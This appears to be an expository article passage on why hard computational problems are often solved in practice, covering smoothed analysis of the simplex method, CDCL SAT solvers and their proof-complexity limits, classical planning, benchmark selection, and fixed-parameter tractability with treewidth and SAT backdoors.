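Travelling salesman, by contrast, stays hard under small random changes. It is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2. If we lengthen every distance among n cities by a random amount below 1/n, a whole trip grows by less than 1, so a trip of length n stays shorter than any trip that had length n + 1 or more. An algorithm that solved the altered instances quickly would therefore also solve the original ones quickly. Polynomial smoothed complexity would require such an algorithm, because 1/n shrinks only polynomially.

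So problems that remain NP-hard when all their numbers are small stay hard under this kind of noise, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Teng proved a similar limit, under a different assumption, for Nash equilibria in two-player games. SAT has no numbers to disturb, and Manthey notes that a meaningful form of noise is much less obvious for such problems. Noise can't explain why exact solvers succeed on large travelling salesman maps or SAT formulas.

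### Objections to the noise

Smoothed analysis is also a doubtful explanation for the simplex method's speed in practice, according to Bach and colleagues, who accept its theorems but question what the noise represents. In most practical linear programs, each inequality involves only a few variables, so fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero. A program with 10,000 variables and 10,000 inequalities might have 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Gaussian noise would make the other 99.9 million nonzero too, so the theorem describes programs unlike those people usually solve.

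Spielman and Teng saw this problem and suggested changing only the nonzero coefficients. But the Klee–Minty cube stays hard for Bland's rule under that kind of noise. The rule follows the long path because each variable's lower limit rises and its upper limit falls as the previous variable grows. If the noise moves each ε slightly away from 1/4, this remains true and the path is the same. The number of steps stays exponential even when the noise doesn't shrink as d grows.

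Another interpretation of the noise, as measurement or rounding error, has two problems. The smoothed bounds improve with more noise, but solver makers advise users to enter data as precisely as possible because imprecise coefficients can slow the solver down. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are also tiny, around 10⁻¹⁶ of a number's size, and setting σ to that value makes the factor σ^(−1/2) equal to 100 million.

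The noise also changes each coefficient independently. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, one inequality has coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. Independent random changes of only 0.1% to these coefficients make the original solution miss the required value by 150% on average. The coefficients look arbitrary but probably depend on each other, and independent noise destroys that relationship.

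### By-the-book analysis

Bach and colleagues propose to start from how people implement and use an algorithm. They call this *by-the-book analysis*. They read the source code of two open solvers, Glop and HiGHS, studied the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. Only then did they choose their assumptions:

- Solvers accept small violations of the inequalities, typically up to a *tolerance* of about 10⁻⁶.
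- Users are told to choose units so that the numbers in the data and the solution are neither very large nor very small.
- Solvers deliberately add small random changes to the limits or the objective, mainly to avoid getting stuck. The developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed that all their simplex programs do this.

In the resulting model, the algorithm leaves the coefficients alone, including the zeros. It randomly loosens the limit in each inequality by at most the tolerance and follows the shadow-vertex rule with a random second objective. The noise is now part of the algorithm, so the theorem holds for every input and does not depend on errors in the data. The expected number of pivot steps is at most of order

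d^1.5 · ln n · √( (M/τ) · ln(dκN ln n / (τω)) ).

Here τ is the tolerance for violated inequalities and ω is the tolerance for the objective. M is the *mean width* of the region, the distance between two parallel planes that just enclose it, averaged over all directions. N measures the range of the objective, and κ measures how strongly the equations that define a corner can magnify errors. N and κ matter less because they appear only inside a logarithm.

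The bound is useful only if M is moderate in practice, so Bach and colleagues measured it on two collections of test problems. In MIPLIB, most of the regions they could measure had a smaller mean width than a cube of the same dimension with sides of length 1. Regions in the older NETLIB problems were often wider, and six had mean widths above a million. The team suspects that these six problems are poorly scaled, but hasn't tested this or whether problems with wide regions take longer to solve.

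This result is compatible with OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because the conjecture concerns paths along the corners of the exact region, while the modified method moves around a slightly larger region. The solution it returns is correct within the tolerance. Huiberts concludes that the random changes solvers make to the limits provably speed up the simplex method.

The bound is still much too high. For 1,000 variables, 2,000 inequalities and parameter values that Bach and colleagues consider reasonable, the explicit bound for the algorithm's main phase is about 20 trillion steps, while practical experience suggests thousands. The bound also predicts that a tolerance 100 times smaller could make the method up to ten times slower, but they know of no report of so large an effect.

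Their model also uses the shadow-vertex pivot rule, which is slower in practice than the steepest-edge rule and difficult to follow with rounded numbers. Most solvers therefore use versions of steepest edge, but theorists still lack the tools to prove a comparable bound for it.

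## How SAT solvers and planners work, and where they fail

SAT solvers handle formulas with millions of variables that describe circuits, programs or timetables, and smoothed analysis can't explain why. Nearly all the leading solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which extends the guess-and-backtrack procedure from the random 3-SAT experiments by recording the reason a guess failed as a new clause.

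### Learning from a conflict

Take this formula with six variables:

1. not a or b
2. not c or d
3. not b or not e or f
4. not e or not f

A CDCL solver might proceed as follows.

- **Decision and propagation.** It guesses that a is true. Clause 1 then forces b to be true.
- It guesses that c is true, and clause 2 forces d to be true.
- It guesses that e is true, and clause 4 forces f to be false.
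- **Conflict.** Every part of clause 3 is now false.
- **Learned clause.** The solver combines clause 3 with clause 4, which had forced the value of f. If f is true, clause 4 requires "not e". If f is false, clause 3 requires "not b or not e". So "not b or not e" holds in either case, and the solver adds it as clause 5.
- **Backjump.** The value of b dates from the first guess and that of e from the third. The solver returns to the point just after the first guess, cancelling the guess about c as well. Since b is true there, clause 5 forces e to be false.

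If the solver again guesses that c is true, d must be true, and either value of f now completes a solution. In longer conflicts, the solver repeats the combining step, working backwards through the forced values, until the new clause contains only one variable set since the latest guess. The clause then forces that variable's value after the jump.

The older procedure would also have changed e to false, but without keeping clause 5. If it had guessed 20 unrelated variables between b and e, it might have run into the same conflict again under each of their million combinations.

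Solvers also need rules for choosing the next guess and for discarding learned clauses, which can number in the millions. Baud-Berthier, Giráldez-Cru and Simon describe the usual rules in *On the community structure of Bounded Model Checking SAT problems*. Each variable has a score that rises when the variable takes part in a conflict and otherwise gradually falls. The solver guesses the variable with the highest score, which keeps the search close to recent conflicts. To rate a learned clause, the solver groups the clause's variables by the most recent guess at the time each got its value, then counts the groups. Clause 5 has a rating of 2. Clauses with low ratings tend to be useful, so solvers delete those with high ratings first.

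### Heavy tails and restarts

Solvers regularly abandon all their current guesses and start again. The reason comes from experiments in the late 1990s, in which Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues made a solver choose at random between equally promising variables and ran it many times on the same instance. Some runs finished almost at once, while others took thousands of times longer. The running times had a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of a run lasting more than t steps shrank only as a power of t.

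Suppose this chance is 1/√t. Half of all runs then finish within four steps, but one in 100 takes more than 10,000 steps and one in 1,000 takes more than a million. The average number of steps is infinite. A real search tree is finite, so its average is too, but it can be enormous. If the solver restarts every four steps, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The solver then needs at most eight steps on average, and has about a one in 1,000 chance of still running after 40.

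Long runs happen when an early guess traps the solver in a large subproblem without a solution, as with Gent and Walsh's formula that took 350 million branches. Restarting can get the solver out, and in CDCL it loses little because the solver keeps its learned clauses and scores. Many solvers restart on a fixed schedule of mostly short runs with occasional longer ones. According to Baud-Berthier and colleagues, timing restarts by the ratings of recent learned clauses generally works better on industrial formulas, especially unsatisfiable ones.

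Restarts can't help much when every possible run is long, and such formulas exist.

### Results of the SAT Competition

Researchers compare solvers at a yearly competition. The main track in 2025 used 400 formulas, 184 of them new, and gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, a version of the solver Kissat, solved 327 formulas, or 82%. It found solutions for 173 and showed that the other 154 had none. A claim that a formula has no solution counts only if a separate program can check the solver's proof.

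For 2026, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) gives the number of formulas that the best solver in each track solved:

| Track | Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The cloud solver could use 32 times as much processor time as the main-track winner, but solved only 9% more formulas. It finished within 200 seconds, which matters to someone waiting for an answer. But most of the formulas that one processor can't solve in over an hour still seem well out of reach.

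Automatic programming has also improved solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes solvers that AI agents developed using only solvers and formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition. These solvers beat the 2025 winners on that year's formulas. The competition's 2026 rules, in *Competition Tracks*, put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories.

A formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Competition formulas from 2020 to 2025 range from a few hundred variables to 50 million, according to *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026). Baud-Berthier and colleagues note that solvers finish some formulas with millions of variables in seconds and fail on others with a few hundred. The source of the formula matters more. In *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), Zulkoski, Martins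 and colleagues collected about 1,200 formulas from applications and 800 "crafted" ones, which mostly encode mathematical puzzles. Many of the crafted formulas were very hard despite being much smaller than the application formulas. Random formulas from then-recent competitions were too hard for CDCL solvers, so the team used older ones that its solver could finish in five minutes.

Schwardt and Budich (2025), in *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints*, generated hard random formulas that were certain to have a solution, with 4.27 clauses per variable. The solver Kissat easily solved formulas with 200 variables but appeared unable to solve one with 1,000 variables.

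Their own local search program solved that formula. It picks a clause that currently fails and changes one of its variables, usually the one that breaks the fewest other clauses. It also gives priority to changes that leave fewer clauses with several true parts. Earlier programs of this type didn't do this, and they tended to get stuck in assignments with many such clauses. The chance that one run succeeds still shrinks exponentially as the number of variables grows, but slowly. Extrapolating their fits to 15,000 variables gives a chance of about one in 90, compared with one in 10 trillion for the older program WalkSAT.

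### What CDCL can't prove quickly

The step that produced clause 5 is called *resolution*. It takes one clause containing f and another containing "not f", and derives a clause containing everything else in the two. A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is a series of such steps ending in an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

CDCL derives every learned clause by resolution, so when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run contains a resolution proof of roughly the same length or shorter. If the shortest resolution proof has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, no choice of guesses, scores or restarts can make the solver finish in a reasonable time. This does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

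*Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (Beame and Sun, 2026) explains that, conversely, CDCL can match any resolution proof with only a polynomial increase in length if it makes the right guesses and restarts at the right times. But the right guesses and restart times may be hard to find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

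The standard example of a formula with only long resolution proofs is the *pigeonhole* formula. It states that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two in the same hole. For each pigeon and each hole, a variable represents whether that pigeon sits there. One clause per pigeon requires it to have a hole, and for each hole and each pair of pigeons, a clause forbids the two from sharing. Eleven pigeons and ten holes need only 110 variables and 561 clauses. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs that it is unsatisfiable grow exponentially with n. Resolution can't count the pigeons and holes, so it has to derive a huge number of statements about particular pigeons in particular holes.

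Random formulas are hard for resolution too. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold, almost all random 3-SAT formulas need exponentially long proofs. A later argument by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson shows why:

1. The clauses in a small part of a large random formula have few variables in common, so they can all be satisfied together. A contradiction must use at least cn of the original clauses, for some constant c > 0.
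2. Each resolution step merges the sets of original clauses behind two derived ones. Somewhere on the way to the contradiction, the proof must therefore reach a derived clause that depends on between about cn/2 and cn original clauses.
3. Many variables occur in just one of those original clauses. Every such variable must still be in the derived clause, because resolution removes a variable only by combining two clauses that contain it. The derived clause therefore contains a fixed fraction of all n variables.
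4. Any proof with S steps can be rewritten so that no clause has more than about √(n ln S) variables. Since some clause must have a constant times n variables, ln S is at least a constant times n, and S is exponential.

The constants shrink as the ratio rises, so search trees get smaller beyond the threshold but still grow exponentially with n. The subexponential 3-SAT algorithms from October 2026 are consistent with this result because they count solutions by algebra instead of deriving clauses. For astronomically large n, they therefore need fewer steps than any resolution proof.

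These limits concern unsatisfiable formulas. If a formula has a solution, a solver can always find one quickly by guessing correctly, though a wrong guess may leave it with an unsatisfiable subproblem that has only long proofs.

### Stronger reasoning

Other methods of proof settle the pigeonhole formula quickly. If each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, the pigeons' clauses require each pigeon's variables to add up to at least 1. The clauses that forbid sharing imply that each hole's variables add up to at most 1. Summing over the n + 1 pigeons therefore gives a total of at least n + 1, while summing the same variables over the n holes gives at most n, which is a contradiction. Solvers that work with such inequalities can carry out this argument in a polynomial number of steps.

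Another approach uses the fact that the holes are interchangeable. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) gives an example with five pigeons and four holes. We can rename the holes so that pigeon 1 is in hole 4, pigeon 2 in hole 3 or 4, and pigeon 3 in hole 2, 3 or 4. Unit propagation then forces pigeon 2 into hole 3, pigeon 3 into hole 2 and pigeon 4 into hole 1, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5.

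Their program, Satsuma, looks for such symmetries before the solver starts. They tested it on 5,344 formulas from past competitions. For 67 of them, about a second of preprocessing was enough, while the solver CaDiCaL alone could not solve them in 5,000 seconds. On 137 highly symmetric crafted formulas, CaDiCaL's average time fell from 3,139 to 1,250 seconds. On the 2025 competition formulas, it fell by only about 10%. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) describe a later version in *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat*. It alternates between simplifying the formula and looking for new symmetries, and it improved CaDiCaL's competition score on the same formulas by 22%. A combination of Satsuma and Kissat won the main track in 2026.

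Parity reasoning is a third way to avoid long resolution proofs. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. Adding the equations x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1 modulo 2 gives 0 = 1, because each variable occurs twice. Larger systems of this type, called *Tseitin formulas*, require exponentially long resolution proofs, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. Some solvers detect such equations and treat them separately.

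Beame and Sun built parity reasoning into CDCL itself. Their solver, Xorcle, can guess that x and y differ without choosing a value for either, and can learn clauses made of such equations. Its running time appears to grow only polynomially on Tseitin formulas and on a version of the pigeonhole formula in which every hole must also hold exactly one pigeon. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, each variable appears twice in the equations, but the right-hand sides add up to 2n + 1, which is odd, so the equations contradict each other modulo 2. None of the other solvers in the comparison scaled well on this version.

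Practical solvers combine several of these methods. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner of that year's parallel track, which runs linear elimination, variable elimination and symmetry breaking before and alongside its main search. Each method helps only when a formula has a regularity that the method can detect. Large random formulas almost never have useful symmetries or hidden parity equations, so none of these methods helps with them.

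### Classical planning

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *classical planning*, the whole state and the exact effect of every action are known. A state lists which facts are true and which are false. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it is taken; *add effects*, which it makes true; and *delete effects*, which it makes false.

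Suppose a van is at depot A, a parcel is at depot B, and the goal is to get the parcel to A. Five facts can be true or false: "van at A", "van at B", "parcel at A", "parcel at B" and "parcel in van". Driving from A to B has the precondition "van at A", adds "van at B" and deletes "van at A". The shortest plan has four steps: drive to B, load the parcel, drive to A and unload it.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. A plan doesn't always serve as a short proof that one exists, because even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 30 discs takes 2³⁰ − 1 moves, or about a billion.

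As with SAT, this worst case covers all possible sets of actions. Particular *domains*, such as delivery or stacking blocks, are often much easier. One can solve any block-stacking task by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard.

### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed turning planning into SAT. One fixes a number of steps k and creates a variable for each fact at each time and for each action at each step. For k = 4, the van example needs 5 × 5 variables for facts and 6 × 4 for actions, or 49 in all. The clauses state that

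- the facts at time 0 match the starting state, and the parcel is at A at time 4
- an action at any step implies its preconditions just before and its effects just after, as in "not (load at B in step 2) or (van at B at time 1)"
- a fact changes only if some action changes it
- at most one action happens in each step.

The formulas for k = 1, 2 and 3 are unsatisfiable, and a solution for k = 4 gives the plan. Engineers use nearly the same construction to look for faults in circuits, with an unsafe state as the "goal".

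This method lets planners use every improvement in SAT solvers, and the failures at smaller k prove that the plan is as short as possible. But those proofs can be hard, because a task with eleven parcels and ten vans that can each make only one trip, with one parcel, contains something very like a pigeonhole formula. Proving that no plan exists at all may require trying values of k close to 2ⁿ for n facts, which makes the formulas exponentially large.

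### Ignoring delete effects

Many of the fastest planners search through states directly, guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. A popular way to get this estimate is to solve an easier version of the task in which actions have no delete effects. In that version, when the van drives from A to B, it is in both places at once. Three actions are then enough: drive to B, load, and unload at A, where the van still is. The estimate for the starting state is therefore 3, while the true distance is 4.

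Without delete effects, facts never become false. A planner can keep applying every possible action until no new facts appear, then trace back which actions the goal needed. This takes polynomial time, although finding the shortest such plan is NP-hard. Along the real plan, the estimates are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. They never rise, but the first step doesn't lower the estimate, so a planner must look two steps ahead to find a lower one.

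The estimate is misleading when actions use up a resource. If the van has fuel for only one trip, the task has no solution, but the estimate is still 3 because ignoring delete effects also ignores the use of fuel. The planner detects the problem only after simulating the drive to B. With many vans and larger tanks, it may explore a vast number of states before finding that they are all dead ends.

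In 2005, Jörg Hoffmann studied why this estimate had worked so well. He analyzed 30 common benchmark domains, including all those from the first four International Planning Competitions, using an ideal version of the estimate based on the shortest plan without delete effects. For each domain, he proved results about whether it has dead ends that the estimate does not detect, and how far a planner may have to search from any state before it finds one with a lower estimate.

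In 12 of the 30 domains, there are no unrecognized dead ends and this distance never exceeds a fixed number of steps, however large the task. The FF planner, which searches outwards until it finds a better state and then continues from there, would solve these in polynomial time with the ideal estimate. Each improvement takes a polynomial amount of search, and the number of improvements is at most the first estimate. In experiments, the approximate estimates that FF uses had similar properties in many domains. Much of the collection consisted of transport tasks, where actions such as driving and loading can typically be undone, so the planners succeeded partly because of the benchmarks they were tested on.

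### Recent planners and language models

The classical tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition included puzzles such as Rubik's Cube and Ricochet Robots, in which a careless move is hard to correct. No single method was best across all domains, and the winner of the track for shortest plans, Ragnarok, is a *portfolio* that runs several planners one after another on each task.

Language models can now also write plans directly. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested three of them on tasks from the same competition's learning track, written in the formal notation that planners use. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a planner that won the 2008 and 2011 competitions using estimates that ignore delete effects. When they replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless strings, all three language models solved fewer tasks, though the drop was smaller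 than in tests of earlier models. A planner already treats names such as "drive" as arbitrary labels. The drop suggests that the language models succeeded partly because they had read about similar tasks. Today's models are stronger, so the comparison probably understates what language models can do.

### How benchmarks are chosen

The share of instances a solver finishes depends heavily on who picks them. SAT Competition entrants must submit their own formulas, and the organizers look for challenging ones. In the related competition for solvers that work with inequalities, so many instances took almost no time in 2025 that the organizers limited easy ones for 2026, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*. A solved share of 82% therefore understates how often solvers succeed in daily use, where companies run them on many easy formulas.

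Selection also removes very hard problems. Aaronson's warning about hopeless searches applies here, since people rarely encode a problem that they expect no program to solve. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of test data for machine learning, includes formulas that encode attempts to reverse cryptographic hash functions. It kept only generator settings that produced at least one formula Kissat could solve in between 1 and 5,000 seconds. A formula for finding an input with a given output of the full SHA-256 hash function, which protects much of the internet's traffic, is easy to write and fits in a small file, but it makes a poor benchmark because nobody expects a solver to finish it.

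## Fixed-parameter tractability and the structure of real instances

A solver can take far longer on one SAT formula than on another of the same size. Parameterized complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows began to develop around 1990, therefore describes each instance by both its size n and a *parameter* k, a number that measures some other feature, such as the size of the solution or how tangled a network is. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where f is a computable function and the exponent c is the same for every k.

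### Vertex cover by branching

The usual first example is *vertex cover*, the problem of deciding whether k of the n points in a network can together touch every link. A city faces this problem when it wants to watch every street with cameras at k junctions.

Checking every group of k points takes on the order of nᵏ steps. A better algorithm picks any uncovered link. At least one of its two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm adds one end and continues with k − 1. If that fails, it tries the other end instead. It makes at most k choices in a row, so there are at most 2ᵏ branches. Each branch takes about n steps, for a total of about 2ᵏn.

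For n = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about 10 million steps, which would take a hundredth of a second at a billion steps per second. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps would need 10⁴⁰ steps, or 3 × 10²³ years. The branching algorithm is still exponential in k, however, and would take about 365,000 years for k = 60. Better branching rules make larger values of k practical. An algorithm that David Harris and N. S. Narayanaswamy published in 2022 lowers the base from 2 to about 1.253, and 1.253⁶⁰ is about 750,000.

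Many FPT algorithms start with *kernelization*, a polynomial-time procedure that replaces the instance with an equivalent one, the *kernel*, whose size is bounded by a function of k. In vertex cover with k = 10, any point with more than ten links must be in the cover, because otherwise all its neighbours would have to be. The procedure puts each such point in the cover, lowers k by one each time, and deletes points that have no links left. Every remaining point then has at most ten links, so ten points can cover at most 100 links and have at most 100 neighbours. If more than 100 links or 110 points remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, a graph that started with 10,000 points now has at most 110. Every FPT problem has a kernel of some size. If n is at most f(k), the instance is already small enough. If n is larger, the algorithm's running time of f(k) · nᶜ is less than n^(c+1), so it can solve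 the instance in polynomial time.

### Treewidth

A parameter can also describe the shape of a network. Many NP-hard problems are easy on a *tree*, which is a connected network without loops. Suppose a manager has two deputies, one with three staff and the other with one. The firm wants to invite as many of these seven people as possible to a party without inviting anyone together with their direct boss. This is the largest independent set problem.

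For each person, a program computes the most guests possible from that person's part of the firm, once with the person invited and once without:

| Person | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four staff | 1 | 0 |
| Deputy with three staff | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Deputy with one | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The best party consists of the manager and the four staff, five guests in all. The program visits each person once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the firm. This works because the only thing about a team that affects the rest of the firm is whether its deputy comes.

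*Treewidth* extends this idea to networks with loops. A tree decomposition arranges overlapping groups of points, called bags, in a tree. Every point must appear in some bag, the two ends of every link must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given point must be connected in the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width among its tree decompositions. Trees have treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and n points all linked to each other have n − 1. A square street grid of 100 by 100 junctions has treewidth 100.

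To find the largest independent set, the program keeps a table for each bag, with one entry for each way of choosing points from it. For width w, a table has up to 2^(w+1) entries. At a billion entries a second, filling the tables for 10,000 bags takes 0.02 seconds for w = 10, six hours for w = 30 and 700 years for w = 50.

In 1990 Bruno Courcelle proved that the approach works for a very large class of problems. His theorem covers every property of networks that can be written in a logic with "there is" and "for every" applied to points, links and sets of them. Colouring with three colours, for example, becomes "there are three sets such that every point is in one of them and no link joins two points in the same set". For any such property and any fixed width, an algorithm can check the property in linear time. But the constant factor can be a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the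 power 2 and so on) that gets taller with more complicated formulas. The theorem therefore mainly shows that a fast algorithm exists, and researchers then design a better one for the problem at hand.

The program also needs a tree decomposition. Finding one of minimum width is NP-hard in general, but in 1996 Hans Bodlaender gave an algorithm that runs in linear time for any fixed width.

### Clique and W[1]-hardness

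Nobody knows an FPT algorithm for finding a clique of size k. The branching algorithm for vertex cover doesn't give us one, even though the two problems are closely related. If we swap links and non-links, a clique becomes an independent set, and the points outside it form a vertex cover. Finding a clique of ten points among 10,000 then means finding a vertex cover of 9,990 points, which could take 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ branches.

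Reductions in parameterized complexity must therefore keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. The class W[1] consists of the problems that have such a reduction to clique, and a problem is *W[1]-hard* if every problem in W[1] reduces to it in this way. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for clique. The standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that clique has no FPT algorithm. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares this assumption's role to that of P ≠ NP.

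The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] is stronger than P ≠ NP. Bottesch (2018) explains in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* that it implies a difference between P and NP even for problems whose certificates are barely longer than log n bits. With log₂ n bits there are n possible certificates, so a program can try them all. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore probably leave FPT ≠ W[1] open.

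### FPT ≠ W[1] after the refutation of ETH

ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of ETH removed one reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], but the new 3-SAT algorithms don't disprove it. A search for a clique of ten vertices among 1,024 can be written as a SAT formula with 100 variables, ten for the number of each chosen vertex. The clauses rule out pairs of vertices that aren't linked. Each clause has up to 20 variables and gets longer as the number of vertices grows, but the new algorithms need clauses of fixed length. Splitting the clauses into short ones introduces new variables for each of perhaps tens of millions of clauses, which adds far more running time than the algorithms save.

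Molter notes that M[1], a class contained in W[1], equals FPT if and only if a version of ETH fails. The new algorithms refute that version too, so M[1] = FPT. M[1] contains problems such as 3-SAT on k log n variables, where n is the length of the input. If someone found a similar algorithm for SAT with clauses of any length, clique would also be FPT. FPT ≠ W[1] is still open and a reasonable assumption, but it has less support than it had in September 2026.

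The refutation affected lower bounds for particular problems in different ways. This table omits factors polynomial in the input size, except for clique.

| Problem and parameter | Time that ETH ruled out | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover, size k | 2^o(k) | achievable |
| Clique, size k | f(k) · n^o(k) | unproven |
| Independent set, treewidth t | 2^o(t) | ruled out if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Smallest number of colours, treewidth t | 2^o(t log t) | ruled out if FPT ≠ W[1] |

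*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that the new algorithms solve vertex cover in subexponential time. Because a known kernel has at most 2k vertices, the exponent in the running time can be smaller than any fixed multiple of k once k is astronomically large. Brunner and colleagues show that the older Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out a running time of 2^(k^0.99). As with travelling salesman, the new algorithms don't obviously help if the chosen vertices must also be connected, because the natural formula has too many variables.

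The clique bound would have made the obvious nᵏ method essentially the best possible. FPT ≠ W[1] alone does not imply this bound, since it allows a running time such as n^√k, which for k = 100 is n¹⁰ instead of n¹⁰⁰. Molter reports that Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis that would imply both the old clique bound and FPT ≠ W[1]. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one point from every row in a network of k rows with k points each. There are kᵏ ways to choose the points, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) steps.

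Molter's treewidth bounds rely on graphs whose treewidth is tiny compared with their size. Earlier reductions turn the search for a clique of size k into an independent-set problem of treewidth at most g(k) log₂ n, for some function g. Standard dynamic programming then takes about n^g(k) steps. If an algorithm could divide the exponent by g(k) once the treewidth was large enough, it would need only about n steps, and clique would be fixed-parameter tractable. The argument also requires the threshold for "large enough" to be computable.

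The belief that even the base 2 cannot be lowered used to rest on the strong version of ETH, which is also false. Lampis (2026), in *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*, gives a different reason to think it can't. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT on formulas of treewidth t in (2 − ε)ᵗ steps would also solve k-SUM in about n^((1 − ε′)k/2) steps for some ε′ > 0 and large k. The October refutation of the k-SUM conjecture covers only odd k, whereas a saving this large would carry over to even k.

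### Treewidth in practice

Some instances have small treewidth because of how people make them. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that if a C program has no "goto" jumps, its control-flow graph, which shows the order in which its instructions can run, has treewidth at most 6. This bound holds however long the program is, so a compiler can use it for programs of any length.

In 2019 Silviu Maniu, Pierre Senellart and Suraj Jog estimated the treewidth of 25 datasets from eight fields, each with a few thousand to a few million nodes. Road and other infrastructure networks had comparatively low treewidth, but in general the widths were too large to run treewidth algorithms directly on the data. It sometimes helped to decompose only the tree-like outer parts of a network and treat the dense core separately.

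Researchers usually measure the treewidth of a SAT formula on the graph that links any two variables sharing a clause. In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) observed that solvers' performance is far from the worst-case bound that treewidth gives, then compared treewidth with solving time on industrial formulas from the 2009 SAT Competition. Some easy formulas had large treewidth.

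Zulkoski and colleagues later measured several parameters on about 7,000 formulas. These are some of their averages, with everything except modularity given as a share of the number of variables:

| Formulas | Treewidth | Weak backdoor | CDCL backdoor | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program testing (Agile track) | 16% | 1% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Other applications | 32% | 3% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Random | 82% | 11% | 64% | 0.14 |

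The treewidths are upper bounds from a heuristic, so the true values may be lower. But for an application formula with 10,000 variables, a treewidth of 32% of the variables is 3,200, which means tables with 2³²⁰¹ entries. The treewidth theorem therefore can't explain why solvers handle such formulas.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a small set of key variables. Once they have values, a fast method can deal with the rest of the formula. Gaspers (2013), in *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, uses this example, here with the letters changed:

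(a or b) and (not b or c or not d) and (a or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Whichever value d takes, no remaining clause has more than two variables, and a linear-time algorithm solves such formulas. So d alone is a *strong* backdoor, meaning that every assignment to it leaves an easy formula. With a strong backdoor of k variables, a program needs to solve at most 2ᵏ easy formulas. A *weak* backdoor needs only one assignment that leaves an easy, satisfiable formula, so only satisfiable formulas have one.

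The weak backdoors found in planning and competition formulas can be very small. Gaspers reproduces results from 2011 by Li and van Beek, whose programs searched for them. A logistics problem with 4,713 variables had a backdoor of 22 variables, and a block-stacking problem with 3,016 variables had a backdoor of three. In larger formulas from a 2008 competition, the backdoors typically contained hundreds of variables, though usually less than 0.5% of the total.

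Trying all values of 22 variables takes about 4 million attempts, but the solver first has to find those 22, and there are about 5 × 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 22 variables from 4,713. Finding a backdoor is sometimes FPT. In a 3-SAT formula, a strong backdoor to 2-SAT must contain a variable from every three-variable clause, so a program can branch three ways on each uncovered clause, much as in vertex cover. But for unit propagation, the method CDCL solvers use, finding a smallest backdoor is at least as hard as any W[1] problem, even when every clause has three variables.

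A backdoor with hundreds of variables is also too large for the 2ᵏ bound to be useful. Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to find any nontrivial bound on the size of strong backdoors in their formulas, and they found weak backdoors for only 306 of 1,238 application formulas. They also defined a type of backdoor closer to how real solvers work, in which CDCL may guess only backdoor variables but can learn clauses and restart. These backdoors can be exponentially smaller than those under an earlier definition without restarts, but the ones they found still averaged 35% of the variables in application formulas.

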